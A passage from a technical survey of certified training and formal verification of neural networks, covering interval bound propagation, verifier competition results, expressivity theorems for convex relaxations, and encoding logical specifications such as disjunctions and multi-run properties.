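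The final check can also use a short time limit. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the fronts did not change. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Cutting the number of search trials did more harm, so computing time is better used for tuning than for verifying the hardest images.

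### The hardest images in the 2026 competition

Longer limits matter when someone needs an answer for one particular image. VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification competition, tests current tools on such cases, using machines of equal cost. Its 2026 benchmarks included "Challenging Certified Training", built from the six MTL-IBP networks described above.

Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had been run on all 10,000 test images for each network. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided within 1,000 seconds. The benchmark uses ten images per network, chosen to range from easy to very hard, and its 60 instances deliberately include 18 of these undecided cases. The competition's time limits averaged six minutes per instance.

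| Tool | Proved robust | Refuted | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| n2v | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The selection gives α,β-CROWN an advantage because it had already solved the other 42 instances. Vibecheck came second here and in the competition's main track. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

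SuperSimple uses PGD and linear bounds but no branching, and it proved nothing. Proofs for these images apparently need branching, even though the training loss included interval bounds. On another instance, Vibecheck found a counterexample in 4.2 seconds where α,β-CROWN returned no result. An undecided image may therefore have a counterexample that a different search finds quickly, which is a good reason to count it as not certified.

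### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for an image covers only the ε-ball around that image. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it covers changing all 3,072 colour values by 2/255 at once, but not changing a single value by 3/255, which is much harder to see. Rotating the image or shifting it sideways usually takes it far outside the ball. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that certified radii are often so small that imperceptible attacks remain possible outside them. These certificates also don't protect against model theft or against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training.

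Certified accuracy is an average over a test set, so it is a good estimate for new images only if they resemble the test images. A different camera or different weather may be enough to make the estimate wrong. An operator can run the verifier on each new input, but without the correct label this check can only show that the prediction is stable.

The specification may also be wrong, as with the collision-avoidance box that had the reversed speed limit. Even an ε-ball is a poor specification if its radius is large enough to include inputs that belong to another class, because robustness then requires the network to misclassify those inputs.

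Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. These counts don't separate false proofs from the other errors. The organisers' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can weaken security. A certificate doesn't show that a prediction is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input, because a successful adversarial example can also have a certificate. A classifier that gives every input the same class would have a certificate for every input. If the system publishes its certificates, an attacker also learns where not to search. Operators who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections.

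Defenders of certification have a good answer to part of this criticism. If an attacker changed an image by at most ε, the original lies in the ε-ball around the altered image, so a certificate for the altered image proves that the network gives both the same class. The operator still can't tell whether an attack took place, but knows that any attack within the bound did not change the prediction. Cullen and colleagues accept this guarantee for attackers who stay within the bound, but are concerned that real attackers can choose other kinds of change and that the original prediction may have been wrong anyway.

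Defenders can also argue that partial protection is better than none, and that researchers writing for specialists are not responsible for how others interpret the word "guarantee". Cullen and colleagues reply that certificates will reach managers and customers who don't know the limits, so those who create the certificates need to state the limits clearly.

The argument for partial protection also has to account for the loss of natural accuracy. In CTBench, CNN7 reached a natural accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, compared with 54.28% with MTL-IBP at 8/255. A system that rarely faces attacks would make many more mistakes with the certified network. At 2/255, natural accuracy is 78.82%, and this smaller loss may be acceptable where attacks are likely and small changes are the main threat.

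## Why loose bounds train well, and what they can never prove

On an ordinary network, tighter bounds prove more properties than intervals do, so they might be expected to make a better training loss too. Usually they make a worse one. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations and certified it at ε = 0.3 with the relaxation used in training:

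| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The tightness score reflects how many images a relaxation certifies on a normally trained network as ε grows. A higher score means a tighter relaxation. hBox keeps affine layers exact and uses constant bounds only for ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. DeepZ, which is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's relaxation, encloses each of these ReLUs between two parallel sloped lines. CROWN-IBP here uses its tighter bound throughout training instead of shifting to plain intervals.

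Jovanović and colleagues tested six combinations of dataset and network. IBP did best in five of them, and CROWN-IBP did best in the sixth, by 0.7 percentage points.

A perfect optimiser would do at least as well with hBox as with IBP, because hBox certifies every image that IBP certifies, whatever the weights. Yet training with hBox gave a worse network, so the problem must lie in how gradient descent optimises the loss computed from hBox's bounds.

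### Jumps and local minima in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues trace the problem to two properties of the loss. One is continuity, meaning that a small change in a weight should not make the loss jump. CROWN's loss can jump because CROWN chooses between two lower lines for each ReLU. In the one-neuron network ReLU(x + w) + 1, x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. When w is slightly below 0, CROWN uses the lower line 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly above 0, CROWN uses the ReLU's input as the lower line, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0.

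Suppose we use gradient descent to reduce this bound, starting at w = 0.5. Each step lowers w, and the bound falls with it. Once w passes 0, the bound jumps to 1. The slope is zero from there on, so gradient descent never moves w back above 0.

hBox has jumps for another reason. It switches from constant bounds to an exact equation at the moment a ReLU becomes active on the whole box. IBP and DeepZ have no jumps.

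The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the loss becomes as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by δ along the gradient and write the output bounds as a function of δ. For IBP and hBox, this function is piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l) for every undecided ReLU, and these ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the function becomes a ratio of polynomials. In the worst case, their degree could be as high as 18 million in a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

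Only IBP has neither defect. This match with the results is suggestive, but there are only five relaxations, and they differ in other ways too. Jovanović and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with deliberately loosened intervals. One version widens every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU. The other widens it by at most that amount, so it is tighter, but the widening jumps as the bounds change. With few jumps, the tighter version certified 81.8% of MNIST images and the fixed version 80.0%. With 1,000 times as many jumps, the tighter version fell to 57.0%. Many jumps can therefore outweigh the benefit of tighter bounds, but a few do little harm.

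Repairing the tighter relaxations was difficult. If CROWN always uses the ReLU's input as its lower line, for instance, a new jump appears where the neuron becomes inactive. Removing that jump too makes the bounds much looser. None of the modifications that Jovanović and colleagues tried did better than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Another option is to leave the relaxation alone and smooth the loss. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at weights θ with an average over nearby weights:

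L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + e), where e is normal noise with standard deviation σ

They prove that this average has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss does not grow too fast. The result is sensitive to the choice of σ. In one of their tests, a value of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

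Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient in two ways. PGPE compares the loss at θ + e and θ − e for many random e, and needs no gradient of the bounds at all. RGS averages the ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted points, which only doubles the computation. On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, IBP has the highest certified accuracy with ordinary gradients, but the lowest with either PGPE or RGS, where CROWN comes first:

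| Bounds | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

CROWN with RGS reached 72.64% natural and 59.34% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, using a five-layer network with 1.25 million parameters. MTL-IBP, carefully tuned on the same network, reached 70.60% and 56.36%.

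This is good evidence that the optimisation was at fault, though it doesn't show which defect matters more. An average of ordinary gradients misses a jump, because the gradients on either side don't reflect it. RGS therefore probably helps by smoothing away local minima. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may remain.

The practical gain is limited so far. At 8/255, CROWN with PGPE certified 22.19% of images on a small network, compared with 25.72% for IBP with ordinary gradients. CROWN also takes too much computation to train CNN7, on which MTL-IBP reaches more than 63% certified accuracy at 2/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes IBP as the method of choice for training bounds, while branch-and-bound verifiers generally use tighter ones.

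### How training makes interval bounds accurate

A smooth loss explains why gradient descent can make progress with interval bounds, but not how bounds that start so loose can later prove robustness. Mao and colleagues found that the bounds tighten during training. They measure this with propagation tightness, τ, the ratio of the true output radius to the IBP radius. τ is close to 0 in wide or deep untrained networks and equals 1 when IBP is exact. In a ReLU network, they measure τ for a box around an input that is so small that no ReLU changes state inside it.

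Training on interval bounds raises τ. For networks made only of weight matrices, Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step on the part of the loss caused by the box cannot lower τ. The proof assumes that changing the weights affects the true radii proportionally much less than the IBP radii, so shrinking the IBP box brings it closer to the true one.

The same happens in ReLU networks, at a price. These are results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

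| Training | ε | τ | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
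| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak interval-based penalty. Its accuracies come from earlier work. At both radii, natural accuracy falls as τ rises. At 2/255, IBP-R certifies the most images. Its interval bounds are about 30 times too wide, but a branch-and-bound verifier can make up for that. At 8/255, the methods with high τ certify more.

Accurate interval bounds reduce natural accuracy because, at least in linear networks, IBP is exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. In a two-layer linear network with two inputs, two outputs and no zero weights, the signs of the four paths through any hidden neuron have a positive product, because each weight occurs in it twice. Three of the signs therefore determine the fourth. So if IBP is exact, the network cannot have one output that rises with both inputs and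 another that rises with the first input and falls with the second. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

Mao and colleagues also found that τ depends mostly on the size of the box that training propagates, not on ε. This helps explain why SABR works, because its small boxes constrain the weights less. With IBP training at ε = 2/255, the share of training images certified was highest with seven layers and fell in deeper networks. Widening CNN7 kept increasing that share, up to 16 times the normal width.

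### Networks that intervals bound almost exactly

None of this shows that intervals must cost accuracy. The restriction on signs applies to linear networks with exact bounds, and a ReLU network can often compute the same function in a way that suits intervals better. Consider the function that is 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

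ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], IBP bounds the first version by [−1, 2] and the second by its exact range, [0, 1]. In the second version, each ReLU cuts off one side of the range, and x appears only once.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a suitable version nearly always exists. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive error. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box in the region,

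[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ IBP interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where [l, u] is the true range of f on the box. The function f can itself be a trained network. So for any accurate network that an exact solver can prove robust with some margin to spare, another network gives nearly the same outputs and needs only one interval pass for the proof.

The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. A separate small network handles each slice by adding up "bumps", which equal 1 on a block of a fine grid and drop to 0 just outside it, and capping the sum at 1. This cap limits the error of the interval bounds on each slice to the slice's height. For any box, at most two slices contribute an error at each end of the range, so the total error at each end is at most δ.

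Such networks can be enormous. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so a grid with only two cells per coordinate has 2⁷⁸⁴ cells. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other common activations, including sigmoid and tanh, and shows that no efficient construction can work in general.

Their argument concerns estimating a network's range. Suppose all outputs lie between 0 and 1. If an error of ½ is acceptable, the problem is trivial, because ½ can serve as the estimate for both ends. For any smaller error, it is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption. As in the proof that exact verification is NP-hard, a network can encode a logical formula. Here, its highest output is near 1 if the formula can be true and near 0 otherwise, so an estimate with an error below ½ is enough to distinguish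 the two cases. If someone could quickly convert every network into one on which IBP gives accurate bounds, a single IBP pass would solve this problem.

That result concerns the worst case over all networks. Training could still find good interval-friendly networks for photographs, but the result means that no fast, general method can turn an existing robust network into a provable one.

### Three points on a line

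Mirman and colleagues show that the error δ cannot be removed. They take three points on a line. The output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0, so the class boundaries are halfway between the points, at −1 and 1. They illustrate the difficulty with a small network that has the right outputs on L = [−3, −1], M = [−1, 1] and R = [1, 3], although IBP returns [−1, 1] for all three. The following network, which is easy to check by hand, produces the same intervals:

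s = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

t = s − ReLU(s − 2)

f = ReLU(2 − t) − 1

It computes 1 − |x| between −2 and 2, and −1 everywhere else.

| Quantity | IBP on M | True range on M | IBP on L or R | True range on L or R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| t | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 3] | [1, 2] |
| f | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |

On M, the error arises in s, the network for |x| from the earlier example. On L and R, it arises in t, where s occurs twice. Both are cases of the dependency problem.

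A different network could avoid these particular errors, but Mirman and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network, regardless of size, IBP fails for at least one of the three points at some radius below 1.

To see why, suppose a network had no such failure. Its output would change sign at −1 and at 1, so it would be 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, some interval strictly between them has IBP bounds that include this output. So some interval [a, b], with a above −1 and b below 1, would have bounds that include 0. Let ε be the larger of |a| and |b|, which is less than 1. The box [−ε, ε] contains [a, b], and enlarging a box never narrows its IBP bounds, so its bounds also include 0. The proof for the middle point would then fail at radius ε, which contradicts the assumption.

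A network can still come very close:

f(x) = 1 − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 · ReLU(−x − 0.9)

For boxes around 0 with a radius of up to 0.9, both ReLUs are inactive and IBP returns exactly 1. The lower bound reaches 0 only at a radius of 0.95. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 10 with 100 moves this failure to a radius of 0.995. With steeper networks, the failure radius gets closer to 1 but never reaches it.

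The function 1 − |x| shows how the positive and negative theorems can both be true. Its minimum on [−ε, ε] is 1 − ε, so the approximation theorem gives a network whose IBP lower bound is at least 1 − ε − δ. This proves that the output is positive for every ε below 1 − δ. When ε is between 1 − δ and 1, the true minimum is less than δ, so an error of δ can make the bound negative. A smaller δ narrows this range but requires a new network, and no single network works for every ε below 1.

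The theorem by Mirman and colleagues can explain only a small part of the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, although they present it as an explanation. The theorem relies on boxes that come arbitrarily close to the boundary, whereas tests use a fixed radius. Two photographs of different classes usually differ by much more than 16/255 in at least one colour value, so there is room between their balls of radius 8/255. The size of the networks and the difficulty of training them are more likely causes.

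Their second theorem applies even when the boxes are well apart, but only to networks with one hidden layer. The points sit at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes and required outputs of exactly 1 and −1. The radius is a fraction α of the distance to the class boundary. IBP cannot prove any such network robust at this radius on all the points if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of them, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This happens from 9 points at α = 0.5 and from 25 points at α = 0.1.

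This happens because a ReLU, once active, stays active for all points further along in its direction. To turn from slope 1 to slope −1, the network must add a neuron with slope −2, and the next turn requires one with slope 2. After ten turns with neurons that all face the same way, the true slope is still 1 or −1, but the absolute slopes add up to 21, and IBP multiplies the radius by this sum. Using neurons that face both ways can divide the excess slope between them but not eliminate it.

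One hidden layer is always enough to classify such points robustly, so the limit comes from the intervals. Adding depth removes this limit. Mirman and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with showing that two hidden layers are enough for the approximation theorem. Splitting the box also helps, as it does for |x|.

### What other relaxations can bound exactly

Tighter relaxations have limits of the same kind, only further out. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask for which functions some ReLU network has exact bounds on every box. They consider continuous functions made of finitely many straight pieces, since these are the functions that ReLU networks compute. For functions of one variable, they report:

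| Relaxation | Only rising or only falling | Convex | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

The triangle relaxation combines CROWN's upper line with both of its possible lower lines, which makes it the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs in a layer together.

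Interval bounds can be exact for a rising function because a network can build the function from rising steps. Every step is lowest at the left end of the input interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' bounds introduces no error. The function |x| is convex, but it falls and then rises, and no ReLU network that computes it has exact interval bounds.

A tighter relaxation is also exact for more networks, which gives training more to choose from. A convex function with ten bends can be written with one ReLU per bend, each opening to the left or to the right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all 1,024 combinations of directions, while CROWN with the lower line fixed at 0 is exact for only one network of the corresponding form. Baader and colleagues therefore expected training with tighter bounds to give better networks once the optimisation problems were solved, and the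 results with smoothed losses agree.

With two variables, even the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds for a function as simple as max(x, y), which can be written as y + ReLU(x − y). If both variables lie in [0, 1], then x − y lies in [−1, 1], and the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where max(x, y) is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for this function has exact triangle bounds on every box.

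A multi-neuron relaxation can find the exact bound here. It keeps the constraint x ≤ 1, which implies ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides gives the bound of 1. But *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these relaxations are incomplete too, even if they treat each layer as a whole and as precisely as a convex set allows.

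In their example, the first layer of a network maps a square of inputs to a set of points (u₁, u₂). The set consists of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

which is at least 1 everywhere on the set. A convex set that contains the tips of both spikes must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the value is 0. Any relaxation that works layer by layer therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less. Larger weights in the last layer make the error as large as desired. Bounding several layers together does not solve the problem either, as long as the relaxation covers only a fixed fraction of the layers. Extra layers that pass their values on unchanged can separate the two parts of the network again.

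For any network and any fixed input region, Mao, Zhang and Vechev construct an equivalent network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. Their proof adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so that range must be known in advance. They contrast this result with the triangle relaxation's failure on the maximum, but the comparison isn't quite fair because that failure concerns one network that must be exact on every box. For a single known box, clipping makes plain interval bounds exact too. For example, on the unit square, IBP bounds v = y + ReLU(x − y) by [0, 2], but it bounds 1 − ReLU(1 − v), which equals v there, by [0, 1].

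Splitting the input region is more useful because it does not require knowing the answer in advance. If every piece remains convex as it passes through the layers, the multi-neuron bounds on each piece are exact, and combining them gives the exact range. In the worst case, this takes no more pieces than branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations, and for some networks it takes exponentially fewer. But each piece needs much more computation, and whether having fewer pieces makes up for this in practice is still an open question.

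## Where general logical formulas exceed interval bounds

Interval bounds can fail on a logical requirement in two ways. The requirement may not fit the form "for every input in a box, these inequalities hold", for example because the limit on one input depends on another, or because the requirement compares two runs of the network. Or it may fit after some rewriting, but the bound that intervals give, though sound, is too low to prove it. This second failure usually happens because the formula contains an "or", and it can happen even when the bound on every inequality in the formula is exact.

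### Compiling a formula into one number

Take any formula that joins atoms with "and", "or" and "not", and has no "for all" or "there exists" inside it. Such a formula is quantifier-free. Write each atom as g ≥ 0, where g is a function of the network's inputs and outputs. The following rules turn the whole formula into one value s:

| Formula | Value s |
|---|---|
| g ≥ 0 | g |
| A and B | min(s_A, s_B) |
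| A or B | max(s_A, s_B) |
| if A then B | the value of "(not A) or B" |
| not (A and B) | the value of "(not A) or (not B)" |
| not (A or B) | the value of "(not A) and (not B)" |
| not (g ≥ 0) | −g |

The rules for "not" push each negation inwards until it reaches an atom, where it only changes the sign of the atom's value. The formula is true wherever its value s is positive and false wherever s is negative. When an atom's value is 0, its negation's value is also 0, so s = 0 doesn't show which of the two is true. A proof should therefore show that s is strictly positive.

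In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) use the same minimum and maximum for formulas in conjunctive normal form, which are an "and" of "or"s. They prove that a network violates such a formula exactly when s is negative for some input. Any quantifier-free formula can be rewritten in this form, though the result may be much longer.

Intervals can bound s without new techniques. Minimum and maximum never decrease when an argument increases, so substituting each atom's lower bound into the compiled formula gives a sound lower bound on s. Rewriting a formula into conjunctive normal form does not change the interval bound, because minimum and maximum obey the same distributive laws as "and" and "or".

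The precision is another matter. For two atoms with values a and b,

min over x of min(a, b) = min( min a, min b )

min over x of max(a, b) ≥ max( min a, min b )

The first line is an equality, so bounding the parts of a conjunction separately loses nothing. In the second line, the left side can be much larger than the right.

### Disjunctions

Suppose a network computes y = x for x in [−1, 1], and the requirement is

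y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1

Every real number y satisfies the constraint "y ≤ 0.1 or y ≥ −0.1", so no network can violate it. Its value is max(0.1 − y, y + 0.1), which equals 0.1 + |y| and is never below 0.1. But when y ranges over [−1, 1], each atom ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, so the interval lower bound is max(−0.9, −0.9) = −0.9. Tighter bounds on the network would not help, because both ranges are already exact.

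The bound is positive only if one of the atoms holds everywhere in the box. The interval test therefore replaces "for every x, A or B" with the stronger claim "A for every x, or B for every x". More precise verifiers often apply the same test. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) encodes each alternative as a separate branch and reports success if any one branch is satisfied.

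Splitting the input box at 0 solves the problem. On [−1, 0], y is at most 0, which proves the first atom by a margin of 0.1. On [0, 1], y is at least 0, which proves the second.

A weighted average can sometimes prove a disjunction without splitting. A maximum is never below a weighted average of its arguments:

max(a, b) ≥ λa + (1 − λ)b, for any λ between 0 and 1

This is the lower line that CROWN uses for the ReLU in max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), with λ as its slope. In the example, λ = ½ makes y cancel and gives exactly 0.1. When the atoms are linear in the outputs, so is their average, and elision can merge it with the last layer. By the minimax theorem, the best weights then give the exact worst value of the disjunction over the box of values for the last hidden layer.

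That box may still be too large, and no weights help when each alternative fails badly where the other one holds. Let x lie in [−1, 1] again and take

a = 1 − 4 · ReLU(x)

b = 1 − 4 · ReLU(−x)

The output a is 1 when x ≤ 0, and b is 1 when x ≥ 0, so "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0" always holds. At the two ends of the input box, (a, b) is (1, −3) and (−3, 1). Any convex set containing these points also contains their midpoint, (−1, −1), where both inequalities are false. No convex relaxation of the outputs, however tight, can therefore prove the requirement. If the box is split at x = 0, plain interval bounds prove it on each half.

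A ReLU is itself a disjunction. In an early study of robustness, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wrote the output v′ of a ReLU with input v as

(v < 0 and v′ = 0) or (v ≥ 0 and v′ = v)

The resulting problem was too hard to solve exactly, so they searched only the region around an input where no ReLU changes state. In that region, each of these disjunctions has only one alternative left. The search can find counterexamples there but does not check inputs outside the region. An "or" in the requirement adds more disjunctions like those already in the network.

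### One rival for the whole region

Property 2 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks shows what this does to training. It requires that "clear of conflict", with score y₁, never has the highest and therefore worst score. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compile it to

s = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁

The interval lower bound on s is the largest of the four lower bounds on yₖ − y₁. It is positive only if the same advisory scores higher than "clear of conflict" throughout the region, which includes intruders in every direction.

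A network that gives "strong left" the worst score when the intruder is on the left, and "strong right" the worst score when it is on the right, satisfies property 2. But the interval bound is negative if each of these scores drops below that of "clear of conflict" on the opposite side and the two weak turns always stay below it. Training would then raise the bound of whichever rival currently has the highest bound, until that rival scores above "clear of conflict" everywhere. A gradient search for counterexamples doesn't have this problem, because it evaluates the maximum at a single input, using whichever rival scores highest there.

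The extra demand may do little harm for the distant, slow intruders of property 2, because "clear of conflict" is usually the right advice there, and the other four advisories should then all score higher. It matters more in an example from Flinkow and colleagues, where the intruder is dangerously close and the network is allowed to advise anything except "clear of conflict". They phrase this as "advise weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right". Each alternative means that one turn beats all four other advisories, so the formula has 16 comparisons. An interval loss for this formula pushes the network towards advising the same turn for every intruder, wherever it is.

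The requirement "at least one turn scores better than clear of conflict" means the same apart from ties and has only four comparisons. This version still requires one fixed turn to beat "clear of conflict" everywhere, but the network can advise different turns in different situations. So two formulas with the same meaning can have different interval bounds, and the shorter one is better here. The engineer can also divide the region by the intruder's direction before training. This allows a different turn in each part and takes one interval pass per part.

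### Rules about labels

The rule "every cat is an animal" concerns labels, which are either true or false, but a network returns scores. A threshold connects the two. If a label applies when its score is above 0, the rule becomes

z_cat ≤ 0 or z_animal > 0

Bounding the labels themselves, which are 0 or 1, helps little in training because the derivative of a thresholded label is zero almost everywhere. Gradient descent therefore has to use the scores.

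The rule also contains an "or", which an engineer can replace with the single atom z_animal ≥ z_cat by averaging the two alternatives with equal weights. This atom implies the rule and works well with elision, but it forbids some harmless outputs, such as a score of −0.5 for "cat" and −1 for "animal", where neither label applies.

Inputs can also be discrete. If a feature is either 0 or 1, the interval [0, 1] also contains 0.5, which no actual input has. Using a separate box for each value avoids this, but as with the sensors earlier, each additional such feature doubles the number of boxes. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) studies networks made entirely of logic gates, with Boolean inputs and outputs. A verifier can write such a network and its requirement exactly as one Boolean formula, without relaxation.

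### Inputs that depend on each other

A box needs constant limits for every input. The condition |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 0.1 describes a diagonal band across the unit square, and the smallest box around it is the whole square. Several narrower boxes fit better. Cut x₁ into ten steps of 0.1 and give x₂ the range it needs in each step, which is 0.3 wide, or 0.2 in the first and last step:

| Set | Area |
|---|---|
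| The band itself | 0.19 |
| One box | 1 |
| Ten boxes | 0.28 |
| A hundred boxes | 0.199 |

A proof for any of these covers is valid for the band, but the network then has to meet the postcondition in the extra area too, where the requirement does not apply.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the dimension. With ten inputs that form five such pairs, ten boxes per pair make 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes, and their total volume is still about seven times that of the true region. Boxes also fit round regions badly. A ball fills 79% of its bounding box in two dimensions, 8% in six and 0.25% in ten.

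The glider drone studied by Flinkow and colleagues has a condition of this kind, as it must be within 2 metres of a path that slopes. For a path with slope m and offset c, the height h and horizontal position p have to satisfy

h − mp − c ≤ 2 and h − mp − c ≥ −2

Each inequality defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Because this boundary is tilted, the constant limits that Flinkow and colleagues use for h are correct at only one horizontal position.

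A change of variables can help with linear conditions like these. In the band, write x₂ = x₁ + δ, with x₁ in [0, 1] and δ in [−0.1, 0.1]. These two ranges form a box, and they describe a parallelogram of area 0.2 that contains the band. A neuron in the first layer that computed w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ now computes

(w₁ + w₂)x₁ + w₂δ

For a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂, the interval shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. The same method can express "the room is warmer than the air outside" by making the temperature difference a new input that is never negative. The improvement is exact only in the first layer, because the next layer again receives a box in which all neurons vary independently.

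Curved conditions need something else. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, discuss the stability of controlled systems. An engineer proves stability with a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and has to decrease at every step. The natural region for this condition is the set where V(x) ≤ ρ for some constant ρ, and it is rarely a box. Demanding a decrease throughout the surrounding box is likely to fail even if V is valid on the smaller set. So Li and colleagues keep the box and change the requirement to

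V(x) > ρ or V decreases

This is exact, and it turns the dependence between inputs into a disjunction. A verifier can then split the box until each piece either lies outside the region or satisfies the decrease condition. The verifier thus builds the cover itself, using small pieces only where necessary.

### Outputs that depend on each other

Output boxes also lose the relationships between outputs. Suppose a network returns y₁ = x and y₂ = x for x in [−1, 1]. The two outputs are always equal, but their box is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and subtracting the intervals puts y₁ − y₂ in [−2, 2].

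Elision recovers the equality if both outputs are the same combination of the last hidden neurons. It can't do so if the network computes the two outputs by different routes:

y₁ = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

y₂ = ReLU(x + 1) − 1

Both equal x on [−1, 1], so their difference is 0. The hidden neurons have the intervals [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 2], and the interval bound on the difference is still [−2, 2] after merging the last layer.

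Elision also requires an atom that is linear in the outputs, so it cannot handle y₁y₂ ≥ 0. This requirement holds because y₁y₂ = x², but interval multiplication gives [−1, 1], which is too loose to prove it, even when both outputs come from the same hidden neurons with the same weights.

### Several runs or several networks

Some requirements can only be violated by several runs of a model taken together. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) study requirements that compare k runs in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. "A person with no income gets no loan" can be checked on one run, but "if the bank refuses a loan and the applicant's income then falls, it still refuses" compares two decisions, neither of which is wrong by itself. Another example requires an image classifier to recognise a digit whenever it recognises a blurred version of it. Their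 largest example compares ten games of a simulated moon landing with ten games from an easier starting position, so k = 20.

Trained models often violate requirements. Christakis and colleagues paired requirements with trained models in 52 combinations. Automated testing found violations in 33 of them, but it cannot prove that the other 19 have none.

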